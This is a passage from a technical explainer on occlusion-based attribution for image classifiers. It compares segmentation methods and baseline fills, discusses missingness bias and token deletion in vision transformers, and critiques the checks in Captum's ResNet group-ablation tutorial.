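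To grade the attribution maps, they blanked out pixels in ten steps and recorded the classifier's score for the original class after each step. If a map is accurate, the score should stay high when the least important pixels are removed first and fall quickly when the most important are removed first. The grade is the difference between the average scores for the two orders, in percentage points. The table gives the grades for maps that assign the same attribution to every pixel in a segment, with the same soft edges for grid and SLIC segments.

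| Way of calculating scores | 7 × 7 grid | 49 SLIC segments |
|---|---|---|
| CIU | 11.6 | 15.7 |
| PDA | 14.9 | 17.1 |
| LIME | 15.0 | 17.4 |
| SHAP | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| RISE | 15.8 | 18.0 |

SLIC did better in every row. For the last four methods, switching from the grid to SLIC added 2.2 to 2.9 points, while the four differed by at most 1.2 points within a column. PDA is the 2008 method of Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, extended to remove several segments at once, and SHAP approximates Shapley values. RISE scores a segment by the average output over the pictures in which it is visible.

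The row for CIU, short for Contextual Importance and Utility, comes closest to plain ablation. Pihlgren and Främling tested CIU only on pictures that lack one segment or keep only one, whereas the other rows also include pictures with random combinations removed. CIU gained the most from SLIC, 4.1 points. When only one segment at a time was missing, all five methods ranked the segments identically, so the choice of formula made no difference. The grade for this design, averaged over the grid and SLIC, was 13.3. PDA reached 16.0 with 50 random combinations and 25.6 with several thousand. Removing many combinations of segments therefore improved the grade more than using better segments did.

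These figures are for soft edges, whereas plain ablation uses hard ones. With soft edges, Pihlgren and Främling could also give each pixel a blend of the scores of nearby segments, which isn't possible with hard edges. Blending raised the grades further, from 17.1 to 17.6 for PDA with SLIC. The grade measures only how the model responds to blanked pixels, and Pihlgren and Främling caution that it may not reflect how useful a map is to people.

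Knab and colleagues tested object-like segments against superpixels using DSEG-LIME, a version of LIME that uses SAM's segments instead of the usual ones. They compared it with four conventional segmentation algorithms (SLIC, Quickshift, Felzenszwalb and Watershed) on 100 selected ImageNet pictures and the EfficientNetB4 classifier. They adjusted the algorithms to give similar numbers of segments, about 21 per picture on average, so that no method benefited from having fewer, larger segments. Each explanation consisted of up to three segments with unusually high scores.

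With standard LIME, deleting the highlighted segments changed the prediction for 72 of the 100 pictures when the segments came from SAM, compared with 39 for SLIC and between 33 and 44 for the other three methods. SAM's explanations were somewhat larger, scoring 0.17 on a measure of size against 0.15 for SLIC, but that gap seems too small to explain the difference. Keeping only the highlighted segments preserved the prediction at similar rates, for 77 pictures with SAM, 74 with SLIC and 79 with Watershed.

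A third test removed segments from the most to the least important and tracked the classifier's confidence, so lower scores are better. With standard LIME, SAM scored 1.12, worse than SLIC's 0.81 and Watershed's 0.79. With three variants of LIME, SAM scored between 0.44 and 0.50, better than either. SAM was the segmentation method in all four cases, so the score depends on how LIME ranks the segments as well as on their outlines.

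In a study with 87 participants and 20 of the pictures, explanations that used SAM's segments received an average rating of 4.16 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for Felzenszwalb, 3.01 for SLIC and 1.99 for Quickshift. The ratings measure how well the explanations matched people's intuition, which may differ from what a classifier relies on. Knab and colleagues found that SAM's advantage on the other tests was smaller for models with smaller inputs, such as ResNet. Using SAM took about 1.8 times as long as using SLIC.

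LIME removes several segments at once, so these numbers don't transfer directly to single-group ablation. The deletion result is still relevant because it concerns the effect of removing whole segments. If one segment contains the entire dog, removing it leaves no part of the dog for the classifier to use.

Vandenhirtz and Vogt found much smaller differences when they replaced SLIC with Watershed, another superpixel algorithm, which treats edges as ridges in a landscape and floods the valleys between them. Their system, P2P, trains one network to select regions of a picture and another to classify the picture from those regions alone. They kept the number of segments similar and measured accuracy and the share of the selected area that lay on the object.

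| Dataset | Algorithm | Accuracy (%) | Selected area on the object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | SLIC | 94.42 | 69.25 |
| ImageNet-9 | Watershed | 93.95 | 67.70 |
| COCO-10 | SLIC | 89.53 | 47.01 |
| COCO-10 | Watershed | 90.05 | 46.95 |

The differences are small, and neither algorithm is consistently better. In preliminary tests, SLIC's settings also had little effect with more than about 20 segments. But P2P is trained on the segmented regions, so it can learn to compensate for awkward outlines. Plain ablation explains a finished classifier, which can't adapt to the mask, so it may be more sensitive to the choice of segmentation. SLIC and Watershed also gave similar results in the deletion test by Knab and colleagues, with 39 and 44 changed predictions. A user checking a surprising attribution will therefore probably learn more by comparing superpixels with object masks than by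 trying a second superpixel algorithm.

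## What should replace the removed region?

A removed region has to be filled with other values, because the classifier's input must be a full array of numbers. The classifier processes these values exactly as it processes the rest of the image. Every attribution therefore compares the classifier's output for the original image with its output for one particular replacement of the region, and a different replacement can give a different attribution.

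The linear 4 × 4 example shows how much the baseline can change the result. With a baseline of 0, the four squares had attributions of 2.0, −1.0, 0 and 0.4. A baseline of 0.5 halves each pixel's distance from the baseline, so the attributions become 1.0, −0.5, 0 and 0.2. A baseline of 2 is above the pixel values instead of below them, which reverses the signs and gives −2.0, 1.0, 0 and −0.4. A baseline of 1 equals every pixel's value, so all four attributions are 0, even though the model uses three of the squares.

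### What colour is zero?

The colour that Captum's default baseline of 0 produces depends on the preprocessing. Most ImageNet classifiers take normalised values. The preprocessing scales each colour value from 0–255 to 0–1, subtracts the channel's average over ImageNet and divides by its standard deviation:

normalised value = (value − mean) / standard deviation

The means for red, green and blue are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406, and the standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. The red channel of a black pixel therefore has a normalized value of (0 − 0.485) / 0.229 = −2.12.

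| Colour | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | −2.12 | −2.04 | −1.80 |
| White | 2.25 | 2.43 | 2.64 |

Zero is therefore a slightly warm grey, about (124, 116, 104) on the 0–255 scale. Making the region black requires a separate value for each channel. But if the model normalises its own input, the ablation routine works on unnormalised values and zero is black.

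Captum's ImageMaskInput defaults to white, so a description of an experiment should name the colour instead of just saying "default baseline". A region that already matches the baseline colour gets an attribution of exactly 0, because replacing it changes nothing. This happens to a pure white wall when the baseline is white.

In satellite images, zero may not correspond to anything a sensor would record. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* that near-infrared bands always contain some radiation and that zero has no physical meaning in thermal images. Even in an ordinary colour image of farmland, a black patch raised the classifier's probability for "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99.

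### Flat colours, blur and noise

Filling the region with a flat colour takes the least computation, since it needs only one run per region, but it assumes that the model treats that colour as the absence of evidence. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested how much the colour matters by running LIME with eight baseline colours, including black and white, made by turning red, green and blue each fully on or fully off. For ResNet-50, they compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours and found that the rankings agreed little better than random ones.

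Filling each superpixel with its own average colour leaves much of the picture intact, though it looks less arbitrary than using a single colour. A patch of sky, for example, still looks like sky. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight colouring strategies and reports that this one hides less from the classifier than any single colour used for the whole picture. The problem grows as the segments get smaller, because smaller segments are more uniform in colour.

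Blurring removes fine detail but keeps broad shapes and colours, so it suits questions about texture better than questions about whole objects. In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) altered superpixels in and around seals in 76 aerial photographs, starting with the most important. A seal detector's confidence fell by an average of 0.97 with masking, 0.87 with noise and 0.27 with blurring. It no longer found the seal in 97% of cases with masking, 80% with noise and 21% with blurring. A segment may therefore get a low attribution under blurring only because the blurred seal still looks like a seal.

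Random noise destroys detail and shape inside the region, but it adds a strong texture. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, compared noise with other fills on 1,000 photographs of birds. They used a segmentation model to find the bird, replaced it in four ways and classified the resulting images with Inception-v3.

| What replaced the bird | Photographs still classified correctly (%) |
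|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3 |
| Blur | 26.4 |
| Grey | 13.3 |
| Inpainting | 8.9 |
| Noise | 4.4 |

The 13.3% for grey is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. This may be partly because a bird-shaped grey hole still shows the bird's outline. The background can also reveal the species. But a lower percentage doesn't by itself make a fill better. Noise could get the lowest figure by disrupting the model's response to the rest of the picture as well as by hiding the bird.

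### Inpainting

An inpainter is a generative model that fills a hole with content that fits the surroundings. It paints more branches or sky where the bird was. The attribution then compares the original photograph with a plausible one that has no bird, which is close to what people usually mean by removing the bird.

Inpainting works less well when the region is only part of an object. If half of a freight car is missing, the inpainter may complete the car, as it did in one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples. The classifier's output may then hardly change, because the attribution measures only what the region adds beyond what can be inferred from its surroundings. That would be suitable for measuring how surprising the region is, but not for testing whether the classifier uses the missing half of the car.

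Inpainters also need enough context. Agarwal and Nguyen used DeepFill-v1, which was trained to fill holes in pictures, not to generate a whole scene around an object. When they kept the birds and used it to fill in the backgrounds, the results contained feathers and beaks. This matters for segmentation masks because the background is often the largest group.

DeepFill-v1 took 0.2 seconds for a 512 × 512 image on one graphics processor, so 14 segments would add only about three seconds. Newer diffusion models, which build up an image by gradually removing noise, produce more convincing fills but need much more computation. They can also be tailored to a field. For example, *IBO* (2024) uses a diffusion model to replace parts of microscope images with realistic non-cancerous tissue. This changed the images less than other fills did, on a measure of perceptual difference. The baseline also has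 a clear medical meaning, since each score compares the tissue in the image with healthy tissue.

### Averaging over plausible contents

Any single fill may happen to be an unlucky choice. Prediction difference analysis, the 2008 method of Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, tries many fills and averages the model's outputs:

p(c | x without G) = Σ p(G = v | rest of x) × p(c | x with G = v)

Here c is the class, G is the region and v runs over its possible contents. Each output is weighted by the probability of those contents given the rest of the picture. Suppose the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 for the intact photograph and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 with three equally likely fills. The average over the fills is 0.4, so the attribution is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Using only one of the fills would have given 0.2, 0.3 or 0.7.

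The difficulty is to find the likely contents. Zintgraf and colleagues estimated them from the pixels around each square patch. In 2018, Wei, Chang and colleagues, in *Explain Black-box Image Classifications Using Superpixel-based Interpretation*, adapted the method to superpixels, which are fairly uniform in colour, so that a single colour can stand in for the contents of each one. Their procedure has four steps:

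1. Divide the range of each colour channel into 8 bins, which gives 8³ = 512 possible colours, and count the picture's pixels in each.
2. Draw a colour at random, with a probability equal to its share of the picture.
3. Paint the whole superpixel in that colour and run the classifier.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times and average the probabilities.

With 200 superpixels, this takes 2,000 runs, plus one for the intact image. These runs took about 3 minutes on the hardware of the time, compared with about 30 minutes for Zintgraf and colleagues' method.

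The method is fast because it greatly simplifies the formula. The formula uses contents that are likely given the surroundings, but Wei and colleagues draw from the colours of the whole picture. In a photograph of a vulture in a clear sky, most draws will be sky blue wherever the superpixel lies, so the average will be close to the result for a single blue fill. Each altered picture also still contains a flat patch, so averaging reduces the dependence on one colour without making the pictures realistic.

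Wei and colleagues usually report the result as a "weight of evidence", which compares odds instead of probabilities. The odds for a probability p are p / (1 − p), and the weight is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the odds before removal to the odds after it. If removal lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.90, the odds fall from 99 to 9 and the weight is 3.5. A fall from 0.55 to 0.46 is just as large in probability, but its weight is only 0.5. Weights of evidence therefore shouldn't be compared with attributions measured in probabilities.

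### The out-of-distribution objection

The out-of-distribution objection is that the target output may drop because the altered picture is unusual, rather than because the region is missing. Training on ordinary photographs shapes a classifier's outputs for similar pictures, but its outputs for very different ones can be almost anything. A photograph with a grey hole is very different from the training pictures, unless they included similar ones.

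In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen, a classifier assigned a probability of 0.832 to "freight car" for an intact photograph. A grey patch over part of the car lowered it to 0.391. Greying out superpixels in the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. The larger drop may come from losing real evidence in the background, such as rails, but the artificial grey shapes are at least as likely a cause, so the scores don't show that the background matters more than the car.

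The hole itself can give the classifier information. Its outline may reveal what was removed, as with the grey bird, which makes the attribution too small. Its edges and pattern may also resemble another class and shift the prediction towards that class, which makes the attribution too large.

Jain and colleagues call the second effect missingness bias. They tested for it by removing squares of 16 × 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. When they blacked out squares in a photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were missing. Across the dataset, blacking out a random half of each picture shifted the predictions towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With only a quarter of the picture missing, the new predictions already had little to do with the original ones.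 The predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least important squares first.

Filling the removed squares with grey or random colours gave similar results, as did removing superpixels instead of squares. Blur reduced the bias but left the objects partly recognisable. Using very large squares also reduced the bias. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures with half the squares missing largely lost the bias. This supports the diagnosis, but retraining produces a different model, and its attributions may not apply to the original.

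### Leaving a region out of a vision transformer

A vision transformer lets a user remove a region without filling it. The model cuts the picture into squares, usually 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the square's content and position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so the user can delete the region's tokens and run the model on the rest.

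In tests by Jain and colleagues, the transformer ViT-S kept most of its predictions even when large parts of the pictures were removed by dropping their tokens. When a prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. Retraining with missing tokens made little difference, which suggests that the original model could already handle them.

One of their tests comes close to group ablation. They trained ResNet-50 and ViT-S to list the objects in photographs, then removed the people from 21,634 pictures by blacking them out for ResNet-50 and deleting their tokens for ViT-S. The lists of other objects changed more for ResNet-50. Some change is reasonable, since a person's presence makes a tennis racket more likely, but the larger change for ResNet-50 suggests that the black shapes themselves affected its output.

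*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows further examples in which transformers classify a picture correctly with some of its tokens deleted, while ResNet-50 misclassifies the masked version.

Deleting tokens also has drawbacks. It requires access to the inside of the model, and the square tokens don't fit a region with a curved border exactly. Jain and colleagues delete every token that the region touches, which removes somewhat more than the mask specifies.

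For a transformer, blacking out pixels is less safe than deleting tokens. In the 2022 tests, ViT-S had more bias with black squares than with deleted tokens, though still much less than ResNet-50. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) trained a larger transformer, ViT-B16, on brain scans and found that blacking out irrelevant squares changed its prediction from "tumor" to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible.

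Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after random removals:

bias = Σ q(c) × ln(q(c) / p(c))

Here p(c) is the share of intact images that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) is the share of altered images. If the model labels half of the intact scans "tumor" but only 10% of the altered ones, the bias is 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.37. A value of 0 means that the shares stayed the same, but individual predictions may still have changed, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

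Their remedy, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and corrects its logits. It multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds a constant to each. Training adjusts the matrix and constants so that the corrected prediction for an altered image matches the original prediction for the intact one as closely as possible. The correction has six parameters for two classes and about a million for 1,000 classes. On the brain scans, MCal improved LIME and SHAP explanations on a test of whether the top-ranked regions alone preserve the model's confidence.

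MCal may also remove real effects. Its training treats every changed prediction as an error, even when the removed squares contained the tumour. A linear correction can't restore evidence that is missing from the logits, but it can favour the class that such images usually had. The resulting attributions describe the corrected model, so it makes sense to report them beside the uncorrected ones.

Sridhar and colleagues found that the bias is strongly related to the share of the input removed, and they recommend a separate correction for each share. Single-group ablation usually removes one modest region, which should limit the bias, but large groups are still a concern. For example, a background that fills 70% of a photograph may score high because removing it takes away so much of the picture.

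### Which fills preserve the prediction?

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared fills by replacing randomly chosen superpixels and recording the probability that the model still gave to its original class. They considered a fill more reliable if this probability fell more slowly as more superpixels were replaced.

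Researchers tested five ways to fill the removed region: the average colour of the dataset, content from a random training image, a colour drawn from the picture itself, a classical inpainting algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels, and a diffusion model. The diffusion model scored highest throughout. Content from other training images, although real, scored low because it didn't fit the rest of the picture. In a vision transformer, filling the region with the diffusion model had nearly the same effect as deleting its tokens, both on the outputs and inside the network. Because the two methods work so differently, their agreement is good evidence for both.

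The results also depended on training. Blücher and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50 with the same architecture. The standard version lost confidence quickly when grey squares covered the picture. The other, trained on more heavily altered images, still recognised the correct class in pictures that were mostly grey. So the bias that Jain and colleagues found is not a fixed property of convolutional networks, and a person can't tell by looking at a picture whether a fill will harm a model's predictions.

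The choice of fill affected the score most, followed by the number of superpixels and the model. The shape of the superpixels mattered least. Flat colours did better with large superpixels, and inpainting did better with small ones. Segments from SAM raised the scores of the simple fills, probably because the outlines revealed what was missing, but they made inpainting harder. Combining object masks with the most compute-intensive inpainter may therefore be a poor use of computing time.

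However, a bad fill can also score highly, because the score is high for any fill that keeps the original class recognisable, including one that redraws the missing part of a dog. The bird experiment measured the opposite property, whether a class disappears when its object is removed. With a good fill, the prediction should stay the same when irrelevant regions are removed and change when the evidence is removed. Inpainting did fairly well on both tests, although the two studies used different inpainters.

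The choice of fill can also change which explanation method looks best. Blücher and colleagues ranked the same explanation methods in 40 set-ups, one for each combination of the five fills, four superpixel counts and two models. They got 17 different rankings when they removed the most important superpixels first, and 23 when they removed the least important first.

### Flood maps with opposite signs

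Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, show that the fill used for a removed region can reverse the sign of an attribution. They studied a segmentation model that labels each pixel of a satellite radar image as water or background. They used about 450 images of 512 × 512 pixels from eleven floods and set aside 20% for testing.

To compare the fills, they replaced one 32 × 32 pixel square at a time. The target was the average probability of water over the area the model had originally labelled as water, excluding the replaced square. The scores therefore measure how each square affects the prediction elsewhere in the image.

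In one group of scenes, mostly wide rivers and large stretches of water, three of the fills gave these results:

| Fill | Squares of water | Squares of background |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value in the channel | mostly positive | mostly positive, and higher |
| Average of the background pixels | positive | negative |
| The square's own pixels in random order | negative | positive |

According to the second row, water supports the prediction and the background counts against it. The third row gives the opposite result for the same model and scenes.

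Each fill changes the image differently. Water usually looks dark in radar images, so filling a land region with the lowest value creates a false pond. The background average replaces water with something like land. Shuffling keeps all the pixel values but destroys their arrangement, so it mainly tests whether the model needs continuous edges. In most scenes, shuffling gave the highest scores along the shoreline.

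Schlegel and Hänsch also tried filling the square with random values from around it and with patches from other images. When averaged over repeated draws, both methods gave maps similar to those from filling with the background average, because most of the random content was background. Averaging over many fills doesn't produce a neutral baseline if most of the fills belong to one class.

Even with the same fill, the sign of a score could differ between scenes. With the background average, water scored positive in the group above but negative in scenes that were almost all water. This is probably because some squares of water contain bright or rough spots, and replacing those squares makes the remaining water stand out more clearly.

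Schlegel and Hänsch found no clearly best fill in a deletion test on 44 images. They removed squares in order of attribution and measured how well the prediction still matched the true water area, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the squares had been ranked by filling them with the lowest value, the average score over the whole removal was typically above 0.7, so the top-ranked squares mattered little. When they had been ranked using the background average, the average score was about 0.6 to 0.7 in three of the five groups of scenes, but in the other two the prediction collapsed early, as it should if the ranking is right. The test also had to fill the removed squares, and noise didn't work because the model labelled it as water.

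The benchmark is an extreme case in that its model has only two classes, so almost any fill looks more like one than the other. With 1,000 classes, it is easier to find a fill that favours none of the relevant ones, but the crossword puzzles show that a grid of black squares is not such a fill.

### Does it help to state the baseline?

A good reply to the out-of-distribution objection is that an attribution with a stated baseline measures something precise, such as how much the output changes when a particular grey replaces these pixels. The model produces both outputs, so the difference is a fact about the model even if the altered image looks odd. Sometimes it is also the fact the user needs. For example, someone who wants to know whether a camera system still works with a sticker on the lens should test it with a patch that looks like a sticker.

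The same reasoning makes disagreement between fills less worrying. In the flood images, one fill tests the effect of turning water into land and another tests the effect of breaking up the water's edges, so their results can differ and both be correct. Schlegel and Hänsch cite climate science research that recommends choosing the baseline to fit the scientific question.

But the reply justifies only the measurement, not the usual interpretation of it. People usually want to know whether the dog's face was evidence for "dog". Inferring that from the effect of covering the face with a grey patch assumes that the patch itself has little effect, and stating its colour doesn't make that true. Stating the colour also doesn't make regions comparable, since the same grey changes a red car far more than a grey road.

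Users can test the assumption on their own model by putting the same fill over a region of similar size that should not matter, such as a piece of blank wall. If, for example, covering the face lowers the logit for "dog" by 2.7 and covering the wall lowers it by 2.5, most of the drop for the face may be due to the patch. If covering the wall lowers it by only 0.1, the patch is a less likely explanation. The check isn't conclusive, because a face-shaped patch may have effects that a patch on a wall doesn't.

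Another check is to repeat the ablation with fills that fail in different ways, such as grey, blur and inpainting. For 12 regions, three fills take 37 classifier runs instead of 13, plus the time for inpainting. A region whose score keeps its sign and approximate rank under all three fills probably matters because of its content. If the sign changes, the result holds only for the fill that produced it.

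## What does the method show on a real photograph?

Captum's ResNet tutorial applies group ablation to a PASCAL VOC photograph of three bottles and two monitors. The classifier is ResNet-18, a small convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Its top class for the photograph is "wine bottle", with a probability of 0.125.

That is low for a top class, although it is 125 times what each class would get if the model spread its probability evenly over all 1,000. The tutorial points out that the model is meant for pictures of one object, not whole scenes. Many of ImageNet's own pictures don't fit that description either. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 validation images in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) and found that 33.3% should have more than one label. The single original label typically comes from the search query that retrieved the image, and often doesn't name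 the most prominent object.

ImageNet also has several classes for bottles, while PASCAL VOC has only one. The University of Waikato's *IMAGENET 1000 Class List* has separate entries for beer, pill, pop, water and wine bottles, so the model may split its probability among several of them.

### Four groups from one mask

The hand-drawn mask uses the ids 0 for background, 5 for bottles, 20 for monitors and 255 for borders, and the tutorial renumbers them from 0 to 3. The tutorial doesn't resize or crop the photograph, so the mask fits it pixel for pixel.

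The "borders" group is a band five pixels wide that annotators left around objects, because tracing the exact outlines would have taken much longer (Everingham and Winn, 2012, *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2012 (VOC2012) Development Kit*). The band can contain object or background. It surrounds the monitors as well as the bottles, so ablating the group also removes a thin rim from the monitors. In other photographs, the same id also covers objects that are hard to identify or too small to mark.

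The tutorial calls the routine twice, once for "wine bottle" and once for "monitor", although the same five runs of the model would be enough for both maps.

### The two attribution maps

The tutorial shows the results as coloured maps and describes them in words, without printing the attributions.

| Group | Target "wine bottle" | Target "monitor" |
|---|---|---|
| Bottles | strongly positive | clearly negative |
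| Monitors | slightly negative | strongly positive |
| Background | weak | near zero |
| Borders | weak | slightly negative |

For both targets, the objects that match the class have the highest attribution. The "monitor" logit rises when grey covers the bottles, and the tutorial suggests this is because the monitors then stand out as the main object. It similarly suggests that the monitors have a small negative attribution for "wine bottle" because they are clutter. Both explanations are guesses that the maps don't test.

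The attributions measure changes in the logits, because the tutorial passes the routine a model without a softmax step. The bottles' negative attribution for "monitor" therefore can't be a side effect of probabilities having to sum to 1. But a higher logit doesn't always mean a more likely class. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If covering the bottles raised all 1,000 logits by 1, the bottles would get an attribution of −1 for "monitor", even though the probability of "monitor" would stay the same.

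### What the colours hide

In the maps, green stands for positive values, white for zero and red for negative values, but a given shade doesn't correspond to a fixed amount. Captum's plotting code first adds up the red, green and blue copies of each attribution, which triples every value. It then divides the map by a threshold and clips the result to between −1 and 1.

The code calculates the threshold separately for each map. It sorts the pixels' absolute values and adds them up from the smallest. The threshold is the value at which this running total reaches 98% of the full total. In a map of a few large regions, that is usually the value of the strongest region, so that region gets the full colour whether its attribution is 6 or 0.6. The bottles in one map and the monitors in the other can therefore be the same green even if their effects differ in size.

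Weak effects can also be invisible. If the monitors had an attribution of 5.0 for "monitor" and the background had 0.1, the background would appear as 0.02, which looks white. The tutorial's statement that the background has no influence may reflect only that its colour was too pale to see.

A small region can have the opposite problem. Suppose a region of 100,000 pixels has an attribution of 2 and one of 500 pixels has 6. The large region makes up more than 98% of the total, so the threshold is 2 and both regions get the same full green. Printing one number per group avoids all of these problems, and this photograph would need only four numbers for each target.

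### Classifying the photograph without the bottles

The tutorial then offers a check of the "monitor" map. It blacks out the bottles and the borders, and classifies the altered photograph. These are the five most likely classes:

| Class | Probability |
|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 0.109 |
| Notebook computer | 0.097 |
| Computer mouse | 0.096 |
| Screen, CRT screen | 0.080 |
| Monitor | 0.073 |

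Although "monitor" ranks fifth, its logit is only ln(0.1087 / 0.0727) = 0.40 below that of "desktop computer", because under softmax the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. The classes also overlap. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, question the distinction between "monitor" and "screen", and note that desktop computers usually appear with a monitor and a keyboard. One ImageNet photograph labeled "computer mouse" shows objects from at least 11 other classes, including all the others in the table. If "monitor" and "screen" were one class, its probability here would be 0.153, higher than that of "desktop computer".

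### Does the check confirm the map?

The check does show that "monitor" overtook "wine bottle". "Wine bottle" was the top class for the intact photograph, with a probability of 0.125, but it is not among the top five for the altered one, so its probability fell to less than 0.073. This fits the "wine bottle" map, in which the bottles are strongly positive. The new classes also match what is left in the picture, unlike the mazes and crossword puzzles that Jain and colleagues got by blacking out squares.

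However, the check was meant to show that removing the bottles raises the score for "monitor", and the tutorial never prints that score for the intact photograph. "Wine bottle" came first there with 0.125, so "monitor" could have had any probability up to that value. Its 0.073 after the removal could be a rise from 0.02 or a fall from 0.12. If it fell, "monitor" overtook "wine bottle" only because "wine bottle" fell further.

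Printing the earlier probability of "monitor" would show whether that probability rose, but the map uses logits. If the removal had eliminated "wine bottle" completely and left every other logit unchanged, all the other probabilities would have risen by 14%, since 1 / (1 − 0.125) = 1.14. "Monitor" would then look more likely even though its logit was the same. Its logit could also rise while its probability falls, if the logits for "desktop computer" and "notebook computer" rise more.

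Both logits and probabilities are acceptable targets. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the choice as still debated and notes that most of the methods it considers use logits. For Grad-CAM, it proves that a probability map combines the logit maps of all the classes, subtracting the other classes' maps from the target class's map. The two kinds of map measure different things, so a check should use the same target as the map it is checking.

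The fill also differs, since the ablation routine uses ImageNet's average grey and the check uses black. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that ResNet-50 performs better with grey fill than with black, and that the shape of a hole can reveal the hidden object. A black, bottle-shaped hole looks rather like a dark wine bottle. "Wine bottle" still dropped out of the top five, so this effect can't have been very strong.

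The check also removes the borders together with the bottles. Both groups have negative attributions for "monitor", so even a proven rise could come from either group or from the two combined. The borders run around the monitors, so removing them draws a black line around each screen. The tutorial suggests that ablating the borders may help by framing the monitors, and a black line would make a more convincing frame than a grey one. Some of the probability of "monitor" and "screen" may therefore come from the added frame.

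Even a change of the top class is weak evidence for an explanation, because blacking out random regions can change it about as often. Jain and colleagues used a similar check to compare explanations. They blacked out the top-ranked regions of a photograph and checked whether ResNet-50's prediction changed. They tested the network's own LIME explanation, one from a copy trained with a different random seed, one from a vision transformer, and a random one. All four changed the predictions at about the same rate.

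### A better check

Greying out only the bottles and comparing the "monitor" logit before and after would be a good test of the code, and could reveal a wrong class number or a misaligned mask. It would add no information about the bottles, because the ablation routine has already made exactly this comparison. A test that did add information would have to be able to fail even when the map is computed correctly.

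The claim to test is that the bottles themselves hold the "monitor" logit down, and not that any grey patch in the picture would raise it. Like the earlier check with a blank wall, that calls for a control, here patches of the same shape and size placed over the background, away from the monitors. Separate runs for the bottles and the borders are also necessary. With invented logits, the results might look like this:

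| Version of the photograph | "Monitor" logit | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6.0 | – |
| Bottles grey | 7.5 | −1.5 |
| Borders grey | 6.2 | −0.2 |
| Bottles and borders grey | 7.9 | −1.9 |
| Bottle-shaped grey patches on the background | 6.1 | −0.1 |

These numbers would support the claim, because the bottles account for most of the joint effect and the same patches have almost no effect elsewhere. The separate attributions add up to −1.7, so the remaining −0.2 comes from removing the two groups together. A single position for the control patches could be unrepresentative, so it would be better to average the results over several positions.

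It would also help to record all 1,000 logits in each run and subtract their average from the "monitor" logit. This cancels any shift that affects every class equally. The probabilities can be computed from the same logits and show whether the change matters for the model's answer.

Grey bottle shapes may still suggest bottles, so other fills are also worth trying, as is covering each bottle with a rectangle. A rectangle hides the outline but also removes some background, so the control patches should then be rectangles too.

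Balasubramanian and Feizi avoid choosing a colour for the hole. Their method, layer masking, tracks the hidden area through a convolutional network. Before each layer, it fills a narrow strip along the inside edge of the hole with averages of the neighbouring values, so that the network doesn't detect a sharp edge there. It then runs the layer and finds which outputs depend on at least some visible input. At the end, the network averages only over those positions. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet stayed above 70% when layer masking removed half of each picture in squares of 16 × 16 pixels. The method needs access to the network's layers, which is available for the tutorial's ResNet-18.

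These tests would still cover only one photograph. To find out whether bottles generally lower ResNet-18's "monitor" logit, a user would have to repeat the test on many photographs that show both a bottle and a monitor. PASCAL VOC's segmentation training set has 87 images with bottles and 84 with monitors, but probably far fewer with both.

### Which bottle mattered?

The maps can't show this, because the mask puts the three bottles in one group. An instance mask would separate them, and Everingham and Winn explain that every segmented image in the dataset comes with one as well as a class mask. With the instance mask, the photograph has seven groups: three bottles, two monitors, the background and the borders. Ablating each takes eight runs instead of five.

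Because one bottle may compensate for the removal of another, it is better still to test every combination. This is easy with three bottles, which give only 2³ = 8 versions of the photograph, from all three present to none. The versions with one bottle show whether any single bottle is enough to keep the "wine bottle" logit high, and the versions with two show whether the logit stays high without the third.

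## What does a negative attribution mean?

A negative attribution means that replacing the region with the baseline raised the target output. In *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024) likewise say that removing a pixel with a negative score makes the target class more probable.

A region gets a negative attribution when replacing it raises the target class's output. The output can rise because the region was lowering the target's logit or supporting a rival class, and in both cases the region is evidence against the target. It can also rise because the region was clutter that diluted the evidence elsewhere, which doesn't count against the target, or because the fill itself looks like the target, in which case the rise isn't evidence about the region. People often call a region with a negative attribution evidence against the class. Zintgraf and colleagues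 do so too, but they add that the removed information may be "conflicting or irritating", and irritating information need not count against any class.

### Features that lower the target's own logit

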